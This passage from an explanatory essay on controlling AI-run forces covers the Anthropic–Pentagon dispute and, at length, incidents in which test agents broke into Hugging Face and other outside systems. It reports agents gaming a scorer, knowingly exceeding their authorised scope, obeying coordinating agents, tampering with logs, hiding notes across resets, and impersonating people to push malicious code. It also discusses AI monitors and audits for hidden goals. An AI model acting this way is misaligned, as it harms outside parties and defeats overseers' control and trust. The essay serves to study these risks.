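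The Department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in the uses Anthropic feared: mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, WFMD reports. If that is true, the restrictions would hardly have limited the Department, and the dispute was mainly about who had the right to impose them.

The government has a serious argument on that question. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* says that officials who answer to the president and the public must make decisions about war. It adds that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. Michael claimed that, at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders had expected the Department to call for permission whenever it needed an exception. A commander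 under attack could hardly wait for a company's permission, and Amodei is not an elected official. Anyone who worries about an AI company's chief executive building an army loyal to himself should also hesitate to let him decide what the national army may do.

But "any lawful use" lets the government's own lawyers decide what is allowed where the law is unclear, and it permits anything the law doesn't address. Anthropic's two restrictions would have ruled out some of these uses. They were a poor substitute for legislation, because a company can change its policy and the government can switch to another supplier.

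### What the courts decided

The Department had used two different laws against Anthropic, so the company had to sue in two courts. It won in one and lost in the other.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling | Judge Lin, 27 August 2026 | Appeals court, 2 to 1, 25 September 2026 |
| Law at issue | A defence procurement law from 2010 | A federal supply chain law from 2018 |
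| Winner | Anthropic, on nearly every claim | The Department |
| Main reason | The government was punishing criticism and had no real basis for fearing sabotage | Restrictions in Claude could make it unreliable, whatever Anthropic's motives |

In both cases, the courts had to decide whether the Department could label Anthropic a risk and exclude it from other firms' military work. Both sides accepted that the Department could choose another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch.

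The rulings seem to disagree about how Claude's limits work. Judge Lin found that the military usage policy was "purely contractual". Anthropic couldn't see what the Department typed into Claude, and it couldn't change a model or shut it down once the Department had it. The Washington majority said that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a god complex* (2026) had also described limits in both the contract and the model.

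Both descriptions can be true. Training affects what a model will refuse. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude rejected some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. But a finished copy doesn't change after delivery, so Anthropic would have to put any new refusal into the next model and hope the Department installed it. The Department and its cloud providers test each new model first. They would have to worry about a refusal that stayed hidden during the tests and appeared in a war, just as inspectors would have to worry about a secret loyalty.

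The Washington majority thought the Department could reasonably fear something of this kind. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). She thought the law wasn't meant for a contractor that enforces its restrictions openly and honestly. Her reading seems closer to the ordinary idea of sabotage, because saboteurs don't usually disclose in advance what they will refuse to do.

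On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse (2026) thought the court would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Lin's ruling was still in force when the Washington court ruled, but it didn't protect Anthropic from the designation under the other law.

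Without waiting for the courts to finish, the Pentagon was about to finish moving all its classified AI work to other suppliers by 11 September, and was due to complete the move by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). It responded to Anthropic's refusal by finding replacements, as General Xu's superiors did when he refused in 1989. The refusal therefore disrupted the Department's work for about seven months.

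OpenAI, another supplier, announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. It says its contracts set similar limits, prohibiting the use of its AI for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or making high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Amodei, whose company is a rival of OpenAI, reportedly told his staff that the safeguards in the deal were "safety theater". If OpenAI's description is accurate, the Department can accept such limits in some form. The exact wording matters a great deal, because a ban on "mass" surveillance, for example, could still allow a lot of surveillance.

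### Forethought's proposals for governments

Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* treats the dispute as one sign of a wider lack of checks. Suppliers are badly placed to police governments, partly because contracts often forbid them to keep any data about how their models are used, and they can do little about violations they can't see. Lin also found that Anthropic could not directly see what the Department did with Claude.

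Legislatures have the authority to investigate, but Forethought thinks they often lack the access and expertise, especially when the work is secret. The main limits on autonomous weapons are in a Pentagon directive that Congress hasn't put into law, so the Pentagon could withdraw them at any time. Forethought says that no specific rules cover general-purpose AI in the military, even though such systems might one day command battalions.

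The remaining check is the staff who must carry out orders. In December 2024 South Korea's president declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Several commanders refused orders, and Forethought thinks they probably prevented something worse. Tokson describes how an opposition spokeswoman grabbed a soldier's rifle and asked him whether he was ashamed of himself, and he backed down. Forethought adds that the slowness of a large bureaucracy also limits what a leader can do, and that replacing staff with AI could remove this limit too.

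Forethought wants the law to require safeguards for weapons like those it proposed against coups, such as approval by several people. It also suggests confining weapons to certain areas. It proposes other rules for AI throughout government. Officials would have to keep full logs of what their AI systems did, and software would report suspicious behaviour to a court or a congressional committee. Congress's audit office would get more capacity to inspect secret projects, and whistleblowers could take classified concerns to Congress. Forethought also supports law-following AI for government, though it says researchers still have to work out which laws the AI should follow.

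The logs are probably the most useful of these ideas. An AI system could record every instruction it received, which would make those instructions harder for an official to deny than spoken ones. The record would be of little use if the only people who could read it worked for the person giving the instructions. Humans couldn't read logs from millions of systems, so Forethought wants legislators and judges to have capable AI of their own.

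Forethought is fairly optimistic about passing such rules in the United States, because Congress has to pass defence and intelligence bills every year, and a party that controls Congress but not the presidency has a reason to want more oversight. Forethought also admits that safeguards might slow the adoption of AI, and prefers those that reduce military capability only slightly. This preference could rule out some of the best safeguards. For example, requiring three people to approve an attack is useful because it slows the attack down, but a general facing a fast enemy will object to that delay.

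### Talks at the United Nations

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. In 2019 they agreed on guiding principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, but they have produced no binding rules. The talks work by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. An expert group was to draft elements of a possible agreement in time for a review conference in November 2026. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had called for a treaty by the end of that year.

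Most governments want a treaty on autonomous weapons. Many favour banning those that people can't control, or that target people directly, and regulating the rest. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for more consultations, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against. A similar resolution passed the Assembly's disarmament committee by 156 to 5 in November 2025, with the United States joining Russia in voting no.

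Russia argues that existing humanitarian law is enough. The United States has also resisted a new binding treaty and prefers voluntary standards and national rules such as its own directive. China says it would support a ban, but only on a very narrow class of weapons that nobody could stop after launch, that would kill indiscriminately, and that would learn in ways their makers didn't expect. Hardly any general would want such a weapon, so China could sign that ban and go on developing almost everything that armies do want.

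### Prospects for a jointly controlled force

The Geneva talks are about limiting national weapons. Governments would give up much less by accepting limits than by sharing control of their weapons, yet the great powers haven't agreed even on limits. In a jointly controlled force, they would have to accept machines that didn't carry out some of their orders, under rules that a rival had helped to write.

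The dispute with Anthropic suggests how hard that would be. Hegseth objected to a veto held by an American company that had passed an 18-month security review and wanted to keep supplying the Department. He would have far more reason to object to a veto held by China. Under the Washington majority's reading, the reason for a restriction doesn't matter, so a refusal that Chinese engineers had helped build into an American weapon would look like an obvious supply chain risk. Congress would probably have to change the law before the Department could buy such a weapon.

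The government's main argument, however, was that a private company shouldn't set the limits. That argument could support a treaty signed by the president and approved by the Senate, because accountable officials would have made the decision. The Department also already installs models whose inner workings it can't fully explain, after testing them and making sure the supplier can't change them remotely. Two governments could use the same methods on a jointly built model, but they would need much better tests, because each would be checking a rival that might want to defeat it, whereas the Department was checking a supplier that wanted its business.

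Contractual limits like Anthropic's would not work between rivals. If the United States promised China not to use its machines for a certain purpose, China could not monitor their use any better than Anthropic could monitor the Pentagon's use of its AI. The limits would have to be built into the machines, and both sides would need to trust the machines to follow their instructions when nobody was watching.

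## The break-in by AI agents at Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though no human had told them to. An agent is an AI system that works through a task on its own, usually by operating a computer. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking ability, with hardly anybody watching them. It meant to keep each one isolated from the others, but about 1,200 found a way to write to each other, including the 700 that joined the attack.

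OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. The same day, three outside researchers published their own account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of them are from METR, which tests advanced AI, and one is from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They reconstructed events from the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

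### The assignment and the message board

Each agent received a program with a known security flaw and had to use the flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. Under the instructions, an agent that got the flag any other way would fail. OpenAI had unintentionally included some programs whose flaw didn't lead to the flag, which made those tasks impossible. It later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other.

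On 8 July an agent with an impossible task posted a request for ideas where other agents could see it. More than 50 agents were posting within a few hours, and by 13 July about 1,200 had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. According to *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one investigator had assumed that press reports of agents "leaving notes" were garbled and was astonished to find several working message boards.

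The agents quickly worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the research paper that describes the test and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI wasn't running that check, so the agents could have handed in their answers and stopped. Instead, hundreds of them spent days looking for ways to fool the check.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. They had an AI classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It found that 97 mentioned the scorer, 89 mentioned task solutions or other agents' records, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications carefully.

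The agents knew that the attack went beyond their assignment. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one of them wrote. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90 per cent still joined it. Among the few that held back, readers in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* praised one that called the activity malicious and stayed out of it, and another that vetoed a plan to manipulate people. The second had also found the exposed passwords that helped start the attack. Like General Xu's refusal in 1989, these refusals made little difference because so many others were willing to take part.

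Some agents gave orders to others. One sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Investigators sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that traced back to it. It also appointed recruiters, who pressed agents near the end of their time to give up their own tasks for risky experiments. One agent, deciding whether to go ahead, wrote, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective."

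OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents through an official tool, and Wijk and colleagues note that the agents may have taken these messages for legitimate instructions. If so, the agents were partly obeying the wrong superiors. That is hardly better for an army, which needs its machines to follow only legitimate orders.

### How OpenAI found out

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. Agents had been leaving each other notes during training since May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents in an earlier run of the same test. The staff on call traced it to agents using a message board, and advised that the run could continue. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed an internal server. OpenAI took the server offline, found that agents had gained administrator access to it, and fixed the weakness it knew about. It restarted the tests on 7 July. OpenAI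 says that the leaders responsible for handling incidents didn't yet understand how significant the message board was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed and failed to act on several warnings.

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It locked the agents out on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. On 19 July another alert led OpenAI's staff to look at what the agents had been doing, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of these passwords after the attack.

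Most of the attack had ended by then. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Nobody has explained why, but the investigators think some outside process shut them down.

On 27 June, people saw the alert from OpenAI's monitoring and correctly worked out what the agents were doing, but they didn't think it was serious enough to stop. A world authority would presumably watch its machines more closely than OpenAI watched a routine test. But if those machines nearly always behaved well, the authority would also be tempted to let them run, especially if stopping them meant leaving a border unguarded.

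### Two further findings

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a smaller incident two weeks later. AISI gave seven models a hacking challenge across 122 runs, according to its *Incident Report*. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
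|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it says harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases.

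Most of the 19 actions in the table belonged to one agent's continuing effort, and later agents found and used accounts and files that it had left behind, so the table doesn't show that Mythos 5 breaks its limits about a fifth of the time. AISI had also allowed internet access and hadn't told the agents not to manipulate people, and an error in some of the tasks made them look unsolvable by permitted means. The incident is therefore weaker evidence of disobedience than the OpenAI case, in which agents wrote down the limit and then broke it. But some of AISI's agents broke their limits when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of noticing it, but by then the activity had been going on for three days.

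The other finding comes from OpenAI's own testing in September. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, covered the company's decision to drop the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope. This is encouraging in one way, since the tests caught the problem before the public got the model. But OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT‑6 Astra* had described its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within scope, so an improvement in one model evidently doesn't guarantee good behaviour in the next. A general would also want to know how often the model failed, since "not reliably" could mean one task in five or one in ten thousand.

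### Why the agents went wrong together

About 95 per cent of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran the same research model, and nearly all the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reviewed the research model's training and found that the model had sometimes been rewarded for cheating and for breaking into parts of its environment that it wasn't supposed to use. In rare cases, it had also learned to set up its own channels for communicating with other agents. Every copy of the model used in the test had these habits.

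The copies then influenced each other. About 20 per cent of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack when one of them confirmed a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. Within hours, over 90 per cent were taking part. The agents already shared their training and their misunderstanding of the scorer, and now they shared plans too. This made them less independent than the judges in the earlier example of majority voting, who had a common flaw but decided their cases separately.

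Most of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched never used the board. Many had tasks they could solve, so they had no reason to look for another way. This offers only limited reassurance, because a flaw can stay hidden in every copy until circumstances bring it out. In an army, those circumstances would probably affect many machines at once. For example, if headquarters ordered ten thousand robots to clear a city by nightfall without harming anyone, and this couldn't be done, all of them would face the problem at the same time.

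Suppose a force has 10,000 machines, and each has a 1 per cent chance per year of turning against its orders. If the machines fail independently, about 100 will fail each year and almost never more than 150, so a reserve of a few hundred loyal machines could deal with them. Now suppose that all the machines share one flaw, which has a 1 per cent chance per year of being triggered. The average is still 100 failures a year, but in a typical century the authority would have 99 years without failures and one in which it lost the whole force. The chance of losing the whole force at least once in fifty years is about 39 per cent. The authority could learn very little from a long record of good behaviour about which kind of force it had.

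The incident also weakens a defence that *AGI and Lock-in* relies on, resetting machines often so that they have no time to drift. Some of OpenAI's agents lost their recent memory when their computers reset, and began saving notes on the message board, where they survived. On 19 July, agents running a different research model found material the earlier agents had left and used it to regain administrator access to an OpenAI server. A nightly reset would work only if the machines couldn't leave anything for themselves or their successors to find.

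### AI systems that police each other

An authority could use some of its machines to guard the rest. Carl Shulman, who wants future robot armies to refuse illegal orders, warns that this fails if all the systems share an interest in defecting, since the guards would then have no reason to report a plot.

Some evidence suggests that AI guards can work. OpenAI uses a second model to review risky actions in one of its commercial products, but hadn't used it in these tests. When OpenAI later tested this reviewer on a sample of what the agents had done, it found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each case. However, the reviewer had no impossible task of its own and had never been on the message board, so unlike the guards Shulman worries about, it had nothing to gain by keeping quiet.

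The investigation itself came closer to his case. The transcripts were so long that Wijk and colleagues had to rely on AI to read most of them. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, copies of which had taken part in the attack. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and one of its summaries didn't make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. The investigators didn't catch it lying, but they aren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

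Rewarding informers might help by giving the guards a reason to stay loyal. Human conspiracies often fail because a member informs on the others in exchange for a pardon. But that depends on the conspirators caring mainly about themselves. Several of OpenAI's agents accepted that they would probably fail their own tasks so that other agents could learn something, and the investigators noticed none that took help from the others while refusing to give any. Rewards would have little effect on machines like that. Guards from a different developer, trained on different data and with no private channel to the other machines, would probably be safer.

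### Searching a model for a planted goal

The agents at OpenAI hid very little from humans. They tried to fool an automated scorer, but they wrote down what they were doing as they did it. An AI with a secret loyalty would presumably be more careful, so inspectors would have to find a goal it was trying to conceal.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can do this. They trained a model to do whatever it predicted would earn high scores from the automated graders used in training, including catering to the graders' supposed quirks. For example, it put chocolate in recipes where chocolate didn't belong. They also trained it not to reveal this goal. Then they gave it to four teams of researchers who knew something was wrong with it but not what.

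Three of the teams found the goal within the three days allowed. They had the model's weights and its training data, so they could study its internal computations and search the documents it had learned from. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model as an ordinary customer would, did not find the goal.

Three out of four is a good result for a new method, but success depended on the kind of access that rival governments would least like to give each other. A saboteur could also supply false training data. And the teams knew there was something to find, whereas inspectors of a real force would have to decide when to stop looking and declare it clean.

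People couldn't search every new version of a large force's software this way, so AI would have to do most of it. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken and colleagues (2025) had AI investigators examine the same model. A single investigator found the hidden goal 13 per cent of the time, rising to 42 per cent when another AI combined the findings of many investigators. Newer models would probably find hidden goals more often, but they might also be better at hiding their own.

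### Would a force built for loyalty do better?

All of these tests used general-purpose models. The research model that carried out most of the attack was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and both OpenAI and AISI had switched off safeguards to measure the worst the models could do. The models were also taking a hacking test, so they were already trying to break into something. Nobody had trained them to put obedience first, as the makers of an automated force surely would.

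Fairly simple measures seem to make a large difference. OpenAI found that agents in the same test could be over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task when they had the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its commercial products. These experiments were preliminary, and OpenAI has an interest in the result, but telling a model clearly to stay within its limits would plausibly help.

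On the other hand, an army would want many of the qualities that caused the trouble. The agents were persistent, resourceful and good at cooperating. OpenAI found that the longer it let them work, the more likely they were to join the message board. A force hunting for hidden weapons laboratories would need to keep going for months against people trying to deceive it, and to share what it learned.

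The agents also never abandoned the goal OpenAI had given them. They were trying to pass the test, but they ignored the limits on how they could do it. A police officer who is determined to catch a criminal and doesn't bother with a warrant behaves in the same way. Most of the safeguards in a world constitution would be limits of this kind, so a force could be entirely loyal to the authority's aims and still be dangerous. We can learn much less from the incident about whether machines would try to take power for themselves, because there is no sign that these agents sought it.

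### Records and retraining

Defenders of automated forces can reply that machines leave records and can be retrained. We know so much about this attack because investigators had over a thousand transcripts in which agents explained their reasons as they acted. After a human mutiny, investigators have to rely on what the mutineers choose to admit.

But somebody has to read the records. Many of the transcripts ran to several million tokens, and a token is about three quarters of a word. Even at one million tokens per transcript, a person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than thirty years to read them all. The investigators used an AI instead. Its six days of work cost about $400,000, but OpenAI provided it free of charge. A world authority could afford that, but it would have to trust the AI.

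The agents had also tampered with the records. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of the total. All of these were small and obvious tests, and they saw no agent succeed in erasing the record of what it had done. They couldn't rule out better forgeries, since a good one would be hard to detect.

The investigators were also not entirely free. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate, and they left everything else out. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, could remove confidential material from their report, and gave them no access to the research model. Critics on LessWrong argued that nobody should call such an inquiry independent. METR took no payment, and the investigators say they stand by their conclusions. But if outsiders could likewise see a world force's records only on terms accepted by the people who ran it,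 they would have trouble learning whether the machines or their commanders were to blame.

Retraining can correct a bad habit across an AI force faster than across a human army, because a new version of a model can replace every copy of the old one. By 25 July OpenAI had withdrawn the research model completely. It also paused some of its training for two weeks and strengthened the part of training meant to keep models within their limits, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

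OpenAI could do this because nothing important depended on that model. If a world authority discovered such a flaw in the software that ran all its police, it would have to choose between keeping the machines on duty and having no police until the repair was ready. It could avoid that choice by keeping a second force with different software in reserve. The repair might also go wrong, since the research model learned its bad habits from training that was meant to teach it something else.
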